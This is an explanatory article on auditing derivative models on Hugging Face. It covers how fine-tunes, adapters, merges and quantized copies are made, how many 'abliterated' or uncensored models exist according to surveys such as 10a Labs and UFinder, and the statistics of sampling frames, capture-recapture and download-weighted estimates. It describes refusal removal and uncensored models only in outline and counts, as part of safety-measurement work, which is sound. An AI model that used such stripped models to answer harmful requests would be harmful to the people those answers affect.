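# Auditing model-hub derivatives: sampling, lineage tracing and what the results support

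## Model hubs, base models and derivatives

A model hub is a website where people publish trained AI models for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) reports that it had 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026. Many of these are derivatives, made by altering an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. An audit of derivatives tests some of them for harmful behaviour and tries to draw conclusions about the rest. Testing every one is impractical. Of the models in Ritch's count, 441,895 are tagged for text generation, and testing those alone at ten minutes each would take one machine more than eight years.

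People mainly download a model's weights from a hub. These are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can run it on their own hardware, change it and publish the result, and the developer cannot see what users ask it, as NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out. The hub is the obvious place for outsiders to find out which models are in circulation.

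### What a repository holds

Hugging Face's *Repositories* describes each entry on the hub as a Git repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. An uploader can therefore replace the weights without changing the name, so an auditor who wants others to be able to repeat a test has to record the version as well as the name.

The weight files usually take up most of the space. A configuration file, config.json, normally accompanies them and lists the model's dimensions, such as vocabulary size and layer width. The description page, or model card, is a text file named README.md. It starts with a block of metadata where, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader can enter the language, the licence, the training datasets and the model this one was derived from. The hub computes most of its searchable tags from this block, and uploaders can add tags of their own.

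Hardly any model documentation on Hugging Face is compulsory. According to its guide *Building a model card*, users can publish a model without a card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words. Models with known relatives nearly always had a card, but the text was often boilerplate. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Most tags are the uploader's own statements about the model. The task tag is a partial exception, because the hub infers it from the configuration file for models built with Hugging Face's Transformers library, though the uploader can override it.

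Every repository also has a download counter, a slightly misleading name. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts requests for certain files, by default config.json, and collects no information about who made them. A company server that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time. In its spring report on open source, Hugging Face (2026) says that automated systems inflate the counts of small models in particular.

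### Base models and what people make from them

A base model is a released model from which others descend. The model immediately before a derivative is its parent, and any earlier one is an ancestor. (Developers also use "base" in a narrower sense, for the version of a model that they release before teaching it to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version is then the "instruct" model. Either can be the base model of a family.) A derivative starts from another model's weights, and people make one in several ways:

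- A fine-tune is a model that somebody has trained further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, so that its weights shift.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model, which itself stays as it was. The commonest type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The repository may hold only the adapter and its configuration file, so it does nothing until the user loads the right parent as well.
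- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and so has more than one parent.
- A direct weight edit changes chosen weights by calculation, with no further training on examples.
- A quantized copy stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. It needs less memory and behaves almost, though not exactly, like the original.
- A GGUF package puts the weights, the vocabulary and the configuration into a single file, a format that Hugging Face's *GGUF and interaction with Transformers* associates with programs such as llama.cpp, which people use to run models on their own computers. The weights inside are often quantized too.

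Quantized copies and GGUF packages are mostly repackaged models, made to get a smaller or more convenient file rather than to change what the model does. A model trained only on another model's answers (distillation) inherits none of that model's weights, so it is not a derivative in this sense.

Hugging Face's metadata has four labels for how a model relates to its parent: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. It has no label for direct edits to the weights, which is inconvenient for safety researchers because some models deliberately altered to refuse less are made this way.

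Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The base model had eighteen direct children: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized (compressed) copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the family reached five generations. An auditor who tested only the direct children would spend most of the effort on quantized copies and miss the other 128 derivatives.

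Downloads are distributed differently from repositories. Quantized copies were numerous in the Granite family, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 4% of downloads across the hub to them. It attributes 21% to models made by supervised fine-tuning and 16% to models whose makers continued the original, general training. A further 7% went to models at least two rounds of alteration away from their origin.

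### Safety training and refusal

Before releasing a language model, developers generally train it to refuse some requests. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), they typically do this late in training, with methods that adjust the model towards the answers people prefer, and the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal. NPR notes that some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that models refuse innocent ones. An auditor can therefore expect even an unaltered model to answer some harmful requests.

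A derivative can lose this training by accident. Someone who fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts isn't trying to change its refusals, but the fine-tuning still changes its weights. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, by an amount that depended on which examples were used. The uploader may never find out that the refusals are weaker, and the model card may not mention it.

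Others remove refusals deliberately and usually advertise the resulting models as uncensored, often with the label "abliterated". NPR reported on 31 May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The total number of models on the hub nearly doubled in 2025, according to Hugging Face's own report, so the label has spread much faster than the hub has grown. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but this includes models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic", so it is not directly comparable with NPR's figures. Some users have legitimate reasons for wanting such models, and NPR's interviewees mention cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist plots.

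Both figures are counts of labels, so they include any model whose maker tried to remove its refusals and failed, and they omit every fine-tune that lost its refusals without anyone noticing. Deliberate removal is fairly easy to find by searching the hub, but accidental loss has no tag, so finding it requires running the models.

### How large the hub is, and how fast it moves

Ritch's total is about three quarters higher than the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues collected for their 2025 paper. The 441,895 models tagged as text generation make up 13.5% of it. The rest includes image, speech and classification models, as well as models with no task tag. The text-generation count leaves out any language model without that tag.

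Counts of derivatives depend heavily on who counts them and how. Hugging Face's spring report gives more than 113,000 derivatives for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, or more than 200,000 if every model that tags Qwen is included. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. It also says the Qwen group grew by 180 to 210 repositories a day over the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, a month-old list of Qwen derivatives is missing five or six thousand entries, so the date of an audit's list matters about as much as its length.

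### From a population to an estimate

Survey statisticians have long had terms for drawing conclusions about a large group from a small part of it. Suppose a hub holds 1,000 fine-tunes of one base model, and an auditor wants to know what share of them answer harmful requests more often than not. Those 1,000 models are the target population, the group she wants to draw conclusions about. She searches for fine-tunes that name the base model in their metadata and finds 800, because the uploaders of the other 200 left that field empty. The list of 800 is her sampling frame. She draws a random sample of 100 models from it and gives each the same harmful requests. A model's compliance rate is the share of requests it answers, in part or in full. Thirty of the 100 models have a compliance rate above one half, so her estimate is 30%.

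Two kinds of error affect that 30%. One comes from chance in which models were sampled. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n models is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either side of 30% gives a 95% interval from 21% to 39%. If she drew 400 models, the interval would shrink by half or more.

The other error comes from the 200 models that were never on her list. Suppose the share among the 800 listed models is 30%, or 240 models. The true share in the population could then be anywhere from 24%, if none of the missing 200 would pass the halfway mark, to 44%, if all of them would. This is coverage error, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it, even if she tested all 800. To narrow the range, she has to find some of the missing models or have a good reason to think that they resemble the ones on the list.

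### The four decisions

Every auditor has to decide which models to list, which to sample, what to compare them with and how to test them. Published studies differ widely in these choices and sometimes report them only in an appendix.

The list shrinks quickly once somebody tries to use it. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) studies a technical fault unrelated to safety, but it documents the process unusually well. The study began with the 500 most-downloaded text-generation repositories in October 2026. Filtering by name to remove quantized copies, adapters and test files, then adding some well-known base models, left 313 candidates. Only 256 of these were readable. The rest were gated (downloadable only after the user accepts conditions, shares details or gets approval), lacked weights in the required format, or had tables too large for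 the study's limit. Two extra lists brought the total to 291 repositories, which contained 280 distinct tables; the rest were duplicates. The name filter suited that study, but in an audit of derivatives it would remove much of what the auditor is looking for, because it drops anything with "lora" or "gguf" in its name.

A random sample of adapters supports an estimate of how many work, while a hand-picked one generally does not. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) uses both. Its main experiments use adapters that the researchers chose themselves, and the paper states that the failure rate among these cannot be generalized to other adapters. To estimate a general rate, it also took a random sample of 80 public adapters, 40 for each of two model families, and checked whether each would work with the parent model that the researchers had specified. Six of the 80 (7.5%) did. This does not mean that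 all the others are defective, because the most common failure was an adapter made for a different parent, with which it may work well.

Hand-picking models is still useful because it can guarantee that a sample includes rare cases. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which measures how much safety small public fine-tunes have lost, started from a census of text-generation models with one to two billion parameters (weights). The researchers then read model cards and chose fine-tunes made with a variety of methods, including some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. They acknowledge that the selection is not random and favours well-documented models. If 6,000 of the 441,895 text-generation models are abliterated, a random sample of 200 will contain about three, too few to draw conclusions about abliterated models as a group. An auditor can also give popular models a greater chance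 of selection, which matters because a few hundred models receive about half of all downloads.

A derivative's test result has to be compared with its parent's. A derivative that answers 40% of harmful requests has lost much of its safety behaviour if its parent answered 5%, but none if its parent also answered 40%. *Safety Direction Adapter* kept only two families for its evaluation, nine models around Llama-3.2-1B and five around Qwen3-1.7B, with a matching instruct model as the reference for each family. A fine-tune of the version released before instruction training may answer many harmful requests because its parent did, and comparing it with the instruct model would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had damaged its safety training. The auditor therefore has to know the true parent, which uploaders often omit and sometimes get wrong.

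Finally, auditors choose which requests to send, how to format them, at what precision to run the model, and who or what decides whether an answer counts as compliance. An answer that gives a warning and then half the instructions can count as compliance under one rule and refusal under another. Two audits that sample the same models can therefore publish different compliance rates.

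## Which repositories count, and how they are found

Before listing derivatives, an auditor has to decide what counts as one model. Suppose one user removes the refusals from a Llama model and publishes the result. A second user uploads the same files under another account, and a third makes a quantized GGUF package from them. The hub now has three repositories but only two distinct sets of weights, because the re-upload is identical to the first model and the quantized version isn't. Only the first user deliberately changed the model's behaviour, so the three repositories contain one original modification and two repackaged copies.

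Which number to use depends on the question. A moderator who has to review pages needs the number of repositories. An auditor estimating how many models to run needs the number of distinct sets of weights. Someone studying how often people remove refusals should count original modifications, because a popular model can gain dozens of copies without anyone removing refusals again.

### Finding the duplicates

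Identical files are easy to detect by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, hashed 5,688,779 model files on Hugging Face in early 2025. They found that 1,182,818 files, or 21%, duplicated another file, and that a third of all repositories held at least one such file. The duplicates took up only 8% of the storage, so on average they were smaller than the other files.

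An auditor can use file hashes to remove plain re-uploads. Large models usually spread their weights over several files, so one matching file doesn't show that two repositories hold the same model. Quantizing a model rewrites its weights, so a GGUF package and its parent have different hashes even though they behave almost alike. To group an original with its compressed copies, the auditor needs to know what each copy came from.

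Comparing descriptions, by contrast, can count different models as duplicates. In *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*, González, Franch and colleagues (2025) searched the hub for models suited to software engineering. They treated two models as duplicates when their cards scored at least 0.99 on a standard measure of text similarity, where 1 means identical. Only 52% of the models they found were unique by this test, and one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 290 near-duplicates. Some of the duplicates were re-uploads, but others were separate fine-tunes whose makers hadn't changed the card. Grouping these together is tolerable in a catalogue, but an auditor who kept one model from each group would discard untested weights.

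### A count of uncensored models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), the result changes by a factor of more than three depending on the unit counted. The company searched Hugging Face's model and dataset listings for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese or Japanese. Of these, 43 strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 have meanings that depend on context. The company also collected every repository from 15 producers it already knew were prolific. The searches returned 17,727 candidates, and the analysis covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

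GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the candidates. It rejected 5,367 of them (30%) as false positives, which left 12,360 repositories:

| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

The size of this collection can fairly be given as 12,360 repositories, 12,182 models or 3,471 original modifications. There are 2.4 copies for each original, which is also the company's own figure. One producer, huihui-ai, raises this average. It published 192 originals, from which other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9. People can also make compressed copies of merges, and counting merges along with the originals lowers the overall ratio from 2.4 to 2.0.

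10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, who remove refusals from models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who repackage the modified models. Only 24% of producers also redistributed, and 61% had published a single uncensored model. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). Copies can remain after the original is deleted, but this concentration is a more immediate problem for an auditor because a fault in mradermacher's semi-automated conversion process could affect over a third of the copies.

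The accounts also choose what to copy in different ways. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, without selecting for uncensored ones. Triangle104 looked for models with uncensoring keywords in their names or metadata. Models with these keywords were therefore more likely both to be copied and to turn up in a keyword search, so counting repositories makes them look even more dominant.

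An auditor who drew 100 models at random from the 12,182 would get about 67 compressed copies, 28 originals and a handful of merges. Whether this matters depends on what she wants to estimate. Suppose ten people try to remove a model's refusals and five succeed. Users then make five copies of each successful version and none of the failures. Of the resulting 35 repositories, 30 (86%) hold models that no longer refuse, compared with five of the ten original modifications (50%). The 86% describes what a user is likely to find on the hub, and the 50% describes how often the technique works.

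An auditor learns little about the second question from testing compressed copies, because compression mostly changes behaviour little. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, sent harmful prompts to twelve compressed uncensored models and to their parent models. The compressed versions answered 68% of the prompts without a known refusal phrase, compared with 72% for the parents. The sample is small, and very aggressive compression may have a larger effect, but these results give no reason to weight a compressed copy as heavily as a new modification.

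Counting originals also shows growth more clearly, because a count of repositories would also depend on how much a few converters uploaded. Heretic, which automates the removal of refusals, came into wide use in November 2025. 10a Labs counts about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before that and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR's figure for May 2026 is over 6,000 abliterated models, well above the 10a Labs total of 3,471, even though abliteration is only one of the techniques 10a Labs counted. The difference in units probably explains this, since the hub's listing is likely to include repackaged copies. The two figures are also nearly three months apart, during a period of rapid growth.

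### How far to trust the classifier

10a Labs made a single pass with GPT-5 and did not compare the model's decisions with human ones. It measured neither precision (the share of listed repositories that qualify) nor recall (the share of qualifying repositories that the list includes). If precision were 90%, more than 1,200 of the 12,360 listed repositories would be mistakes, and these might not be spread evenly across the categories. For example, mistaking a compressed copy for an original would leave the total unchanged but lower the number of copies per original.

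Measuring precision takes little work. If human readers checked a random 400 of the 12,360 and agreed that 360 belonged, precision would be 90%, give or take three percentage points. González and colleagues did a similar check for their catalogue, comparing a Gemini model's decisions with human labels on 366 randomly chosen models. Agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reaching that level took between 4 and 12 revisions of the instructions for each category. The result is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't show how well a different classifier would do on a different sorting task.

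Recall is harder to measure, because the models the search missed aren't among the candidates to check. The company's survey also leaves out private repositories and other hubs such as ModelScope. The company states that it counts repositories throughout, so the 3,471 originals may include the same weights under two names.

The company also counted software on GitHub that uses these models. Searches for model names, application terms and topic tags returned 44,705 candidate projects. After classification, 1,643 remained that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. The company classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

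An earlier survey gives a much lower share. Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models, and two security professionals reviewed the 1,045 results. They found 229 applications and judged 14 (6%) to be malicious, of which 11 were for "not safe for work" role-play and 3 for storytelling of the same kind. Some of the gap may reflect real change between the two surveys. But Lin and colleagues searched only by model name, whereas 10a Labs also used 37 application-level terms, and terms that describe a malicious purpose will bring in more malicious projects. The 25% therefore depends on the search terms and definitions used, and it doesn't measure what share of people who use uncensored models do so maliciously. Most of the projects are also obscure. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), an average of about seven each.

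The application survey shows that the number of repositories is a poor measure of use. Copies of huihui-ai's models make up about 14% of the Hugging Face collection, but only 109 of the applications (7%) use its models. By comparison, 30% of the applications use models from the Dolphin family, which is available by default in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

### Searching by keyword

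Keyword search is the usual way to build a sampling frame of uncensored models, and it works reasonably well for models advertised as uncensored. However, it depends on what the uploader wrote, and about a third of models have no card, which leaves only the name, tags and configuration file to search.

Keyword searches also match irrelevant text. In the software-engineering search by González and colleagues, "debugging", "logging" and "coding" produced almost 90% of the matches, many of them from settings such as "debug: None" or from snippets of code. "Verification" matched models that recognise speakers' voices. Searches for "refusal" or "harmful" have the same problem, because careful developers also use those words in safety notes. Lin and colleagues labelled models solely by whether their metadata contained an uncensoring term. On a test set in which half the models were uncensored,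 this was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Keyword searches miss models that lost refusals by accident, because nothing labels them. This is a worse problem than false positives, which waste effort but which an auditor can find and remove. A likely example is Sushi-Coder, a fine-tune of Qwen3-1.7B for competitive programming whose card has no safety note. *Safety Direction Adapter* scores it 13.5 points below its reference model on a 100-point safety scale, the average share of harmful prompts resisted across five sets of tests. The Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below its own reference, yet a keyword search would have found that model and missed Sushi-Coder.

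Two models from different families don't establish a pattern. The researchers also ran every model with a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have affected the two differently. Still, the labelled models aren't necessarily the ones whose behaviour has changed most.

### Harvesting the model tree

An auditor can avoid relying on the labels by starting from a base model and collecting everything that descends from it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a metadata field, base_model, where the uploader names the model's parent, or several parents for a merge. The hub infers which of its four relation types applies, though the uploader can set it explicitly. Anyone can then search for the models that name a given parent. These links form what the hub calls a model tree, and a list drawn from it can include Sushi-Coder as well as a model called "uncensored".

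The census behind *Safety Direction Adapter* found 2,688 derivatives and ended with 14 models. The researchers took text-generation models of one to two billion parameters released since September 2024, ranked them by their number of derivatives in the model tree on 7 January 2026, and chose the four with the most fine-tunes. They then searched for text-generation models that the hub labelled as fine-tunes or adapters of those four, or of near-identical versions such as the instruct models.

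The search covered only fine-tunes and adapters, which excluded merges and most repackaged copies. It probably also missed some fine-tunes and adapters. The model tree listed 845 fine-tunes and 617 adapters for Llama-3.2-1B, 1,462 in all, but the search returned only 1,253, even though it also covered the instruct version. The most likely reason is that some derivatives lacked the text-generation tag.

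The researchers then filtered the model cards by keyword, keeping those that mentioned fine-tuning methods, with terms such as "sft", "lora" and "dpo", or safety, with terms such as "alignment" and "refusal". This left 1,298 models, fewer than half. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered four yes-or-no questions about whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. The researchers read the cards with the most positive answers and chose models by hand. Finally, they dropped two of the four model families.

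| Base model | Harvested | Kept by keyword filter | Card documents all four items | Derivatives studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 24 | 7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 388 | 26 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 230 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 549 | 159 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 2,688 | 1,298 | 65 | 11 |

The other three of the 14 are reference models: the instruct version in each family and the Llama version before instruction training. So the study tested 11 derivatives, or 0.4% of the harvest.

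The card filter matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method to estimate a rate. It removed 29% of the Gemma derivatives and 71% of the DeepSeek ones, so the remaining families are in different proportions from those in the harvest. A fine-tune with an empty card could not be selected. It's plausible that people who leave the card empty are also more careless about safety, but nobody knows, and the filter makes it impossible to check. Only 147 of the 1,298 remaining cards documented anything about safety, so requiring such documentation would have removed nearly nine in ten of the remaining models, including Sushi-Coder.

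Even an unfiltered harvest omits every derivative whose uploader did not name a parent model. A search for one base model also returns only the models that name it directly, so the auditor has to repeat the search for each derivative to find the next generation. In a family as deep as Granite's, most derivatives turn up only through these repeated searches.

The tree harvest of 2,688 models also doesn't show which ones refuse less, so they would need to be tested. A keyword frame for uncensored models gives at least an approximate answer.

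### Learning from known cases

Lin and colleagues tried to work around missing labels by using a model's links to other models and datasets. For example, the card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't state whether the model is uncensored, but its metadata shows that its maker fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful content. The parent model and dataset together suggest that ToxicHermes is probably uncensored too. In the researchers' test, it answered 93% of harmful prompts without using a refusal phrase.

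Their program, UFinder, makes such guesses for thousands of models at once. It works on a graph, a network in which each model or dataset is a node and an arrow runs from each parent or dataset to whatever people made from it. The steps are as follows:

1. For each node, UFinder takes the text of the description, the stated parents and datasets, and, for models, details from the configuration file. A separate language model turns these into a list of 4,096 numbers, to which UFinder adds a marker for whether the node is a model or a dataset.
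2. A graph attention network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. In symbols, h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤWhᵤ. Here hᵤ holds the numbers for a neighbour u, and W is a matrix of values set during training. The weight αᵥᵤ determines how much u contributes to the result for v, and the weights over all of v's neighbours add up to one.
3. A final classifier uses the combined numbers to label each model as censored or uncensored. Another classifier labels datasets as censored, toxic (containing harmful material) or de-aligned (stripped of refusals and ethical content).

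To train UFinder, the researchers took 1,218 uncensored models from a directory website and from Hugging Face's "uncensored" tag. For comparison, they took 1,218 models from companies and other official organisations whose descriptions claimed safety training, and two people checked each one. They also labelled 171 datasets. In cross-validation, where they repeatedly trained on four fifths of these cases and tested on the rest, UFinder labelled 98.9% of the models correctly, compared with 85% for a language model reading each model's metadata on its own.

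The 98.9% accuracy was measured on easy cases. Half of the test set consists of models that somebody had publicly listed or tagged as uncensored, and the other half consists of official releases that advertise their safety training. Neither half resembles a fine-tune by an unknown user with a three-line description. The network of datasets, the most original part of the design, also contributed less than one might expect, since accuracy on models was still 98.3% without it.

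The researchers then applied UFinder to 17,104 models and labelled 11,598 of them uncensored. To check the labels, they ran some of the models, which 10a Labs did not do. They randomly selected twelve uncensored models for each of four production methods (training or fine-tuning, abliteration, merging and compression) and added the models these were derived from. The resulting sample had 84 models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored. When each model was given 55 harmful prompts, the uncensored group answered an average of 69% without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the censored group. The researchers concluded that all 84 uncensored labels were correct.

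Finding 84 out of 84 labels correct is good evidence that the labels are informative, but it is weaker than it appears. Only 48 of the models were drawn at random, and just twelve of those were compressed models, which make up about three quarters of the 11,598. With twelve out of twelve correct, the error rate for compressed models could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lin and colleagues call their total a lower bound because some developers conceal what their models are, but it is one only if the models they wrongly included don't outnumber the ones they missed.

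Lin and colleagues also use a wider definition than 10a Labs, including any model without adequate safeguards, even one that never had any. 10a Labs counts as originals only models whose makers intentionally changed the safety behaviour. The most-downloaded entry on Lin and colleagues' list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with almost 20 million downloads, and the list also includes GPT-J-6B from 2022. Neither is a derivative that lost its refusals. The totals of 11,598 and 12,182 are similar by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. The surveys use different definitions, and one covers March 2022 to July 2025 while the other covers January 2024 to March 2026.

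Of the 17,104 models given to UFinder, 15,732 came from a keyword search with 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). The rest came from searches for 41 well-known model names, from the directory website and from applications that the researchers had investigated, with some overlap. The graph therefore mostly sorts the results of a keyword search. It does this much better than keywords alone, but it can't find models that the searches missed.

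Even if the researchers had given UFinder every model on the hub, it would still tend to miss accidental losses of safety training. A fine-tune of a safety-trained model on customer-service transcripts has a censored parent and a harmless dataset, so everything around it in the graph suggests that it is censored. The researchers saw a similar pattern in UFinder's errors, where it tended to miss uncensored cases that had more links to censored neighbours than to uncensored ones.

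### Estimating what no list contains

An auditor can sometimes use two incomplete lists of models to estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose one search finds 800 uncensored models and another finds 500, and 200 models are on both lists. The first search found 200 of the 500 models on the second list, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all uncensored models, then its 800 models are 40% of the total, and the total is 800 ÷ 0.4 = 2,000. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ models with m in common, the estimate is

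N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 800 × 500 / 200 = 2,000.

The two lists together contain 800 + 500 − 200 = 1,100 different models, so about 900 of the estimated 2,000 are on neither. The standard error of the estimated total is roughly √(n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m³), here 95, which gives a 95% interval from about 1,810 to 2,190.

That interval accounts only for random variation. The calculation assumes that both searches cover the same population over the same period, that the auditor can tell when two entries are the same model, and that being on one list doesn't change a model's chance of being on the other. The last assumption, independence, fails badly when both searches use the same keywords.

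Suppose the true total is 2,000 models, of which 1,000 carry an uncensored label, and both searches rely on that label. The first finds 80% of the labelled models, or 800, and the second finds half, or 500. If the searches are independent among the labelled models, the second finds half of the first search's 800, so the lists share 400. The estimate is then 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000, which is correct for the labelled models but omits the 1,000 unlabelled ones. The large overlap will also make the auditor more confident, because it looks as though the searches have found nearly everything.

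A weaker dependence between the searches lowers the estimate less. Suppose the first search finds 70% of the labelled models and 10% of the unlabelled ones, and the second finds 45% and 5%. The lists still have 800 and 500 entries, but they now share about 320, so the estimate is 1,250, far short of 2,000.

This rules out the shortcut of comparing the lists from Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs. Both depend heavily on uncensoring terms, as does Sokhansanj's 2025 list of 8,608 repositories. Even if an auditor restricted the first two lists to the 18 months they share and to a common definition, the result would still mostly estimate how many models are openly labelled as uncensored. Repackaged copies would distort the estimate further. Converters usually keep the original's name, so a search term that finds the original will probably find its copies too, in both lists. Matching original modifications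 instead of repositories removes that part of the problem.

A better second list doesn't depend on labels. A tree harvest qualifies if the auditor tests the models on it, although well-documented models may be more likely to appear in both the harvest and a keyword search. A random sample is safer, because random selection guarantees independence from the keywords. Suppose she tests 1,000 of the hub's text-generation models, drawn at random, and finds 50 that answer most harmful requests, of which only 10 are on her keyword list. The keyword list's recall is then about 20%, with a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 31%. At ten minutes a model, the testing would take one machine about a week.

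## Weighting a sample by downloads

An auditor with a list of derivatives can sample them at random or favour the popular ones, depending on which of two quantities she wants to estimate. The model share is the proportion of models that behave harmfully, and the download share is the proportion of downloads that go to those models.

The two can be far apart. Take a base model with 1,000 derivatives, of which ten have 90,000 downloads each and the other 990 have 100 each, or 999,000 downloads in all. One of the ten popular derivatives answers most harmful requests, and so do half of the other 990, which is 495 models. Then

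model share = (1 + 495) / 1,000 = 49.6%

download share = (90,000 + 495 × 100) / 999,000 = 14.0%.

Both figures are correct. The first measures how often people who alter this base model end up with one that rarely refuses. The second measures how likely a download is to deliver such a model, but not what anyone does with it afterwards. Writing that "14% of derivatives are harmful" confuses the two.

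### Drawing in proportion to downloads

In a download-weighted sample, each draw selects model i with probability pᵢ = dᵢ/D, where dᵢ is the model's download count and D is the total for the list. Each popular derivative in the example has a 9% chance of being selected in each draw, and each of the others has a 0.01% chance. The same model can be drawn several times, in which case the auditor tests it once and counts the result once for each draw.

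Let yᵢ be 1 if model i behaves harmfully and 0 if it doesn't. The plain average of y over the draws estimates the download share, because its expected value is

Σ pᵢyᵢ = Σ dᵢyᵢ / D.

The draw has already taken popularity into account, so an auditor who also weights the results by downloads counts it twice.

She can estimate the model share from the same draws by weighting each one by the inverse of its selection probability. For n draws from a list of N models, the estimate is

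(1/nN) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ,

summed over the draws. Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. A popular derivative in the example is 900 times as likely to come up as an unpopular one, so each of its appearances counts 1/900 as much. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, Σ 1/pᵢ, instead of nN. It has a slight bias in small samples but usually varies less.

This weighting corrects the imbalance, but the auditor still tests very few unpopular models. The 990 unpopular derivatives have 9.9% of the downloads, so fifty draws reach them only about five times. The other 45 draws land on the same ten popular models, so she tests about fifteen different models in all. If two of the five unpopular ones behave harmfully, the variant gives a model share of about 40%, and if three do, about 60%. The standard error of this estimate is roughly 22 percentage points, about what she would get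 by testing five models chosen at random. For the download share, the same fifty draws give a standard error of 4.9 points.

Models with no downloads have a selection probability of zero, so they never appear in the sample and weighting can't correct for their absence. An auditor who wants to estimate the model share has to give them some chance of selection, for example by adding one to every download count or by sampling them separately.

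A simple random sample, by contrast, can miss the most downloaded models. A random draw of 50 models from the 1,000 has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten popular ones. The sample then contains no information about the models that receive 90% of the downloads.

### Stratifying by popularity

Stratification lets the auditor estimate both quantities well. She divides the list into bands by download count, samples each band separately and combines the results. Here she could test all ten popular derivatives and draw forty of the other 990 at random. If one of the ten and twenty of the forty behave harmfully, the rates are 10% and 50%, and

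model share = 0.010 × 10% + 0.990 × 50% = 49.6%

download share = 0.901 × 10% + 0.099 × 50% = 14.0%.

The two lines differ only in the weight of each band, which is its share of the models in the first and its share of the downloads in the second. The table compares the standard errors of the three designs, in percentage points, for fifty draws each.

| Design | Model share | Download share |
|---|---|---|
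| Simple random sample | 7 | 38 |
| Download-weighted sample | 22 | 5 |
| All ten popular models, forty of the rest | 8 | 0.8 |

The auditor tests all of the popular models, so they add no sampling error to the stratified estimates. The standard error of each estimate is √(Σ Wₕ²rₕ(1 − rₕ)/nₕ), where Wₕ is the weight of band h, rₕ its rate of harmful models and nₕ the number tested. The sum leaves out any band that she tests completely.

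Downloads vary more within each band in real lists than in this one. In a band from 1,000 to 10,000 downloads, the most popular model can have ten times as many as the least popular. To estimate the download share, the auditor therefore has to weight the models within each band by their downloads too, or use narrower bands. Models with no downloads can have their own band, which affects only the model share.

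Some auditors test only the most popular models. Even without random sampling, this can greatly narrow the possible range of the download share. The ten popular derivatives account for 90.1% of downloads, and the harmful one among them accounts for 9.0%. The download share is therefore between 9.0%, if none of the other 990 is harmful, and 18.9%, if all of them are. With the same ten tests, the model share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.1%.

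### When no harmful model turns up

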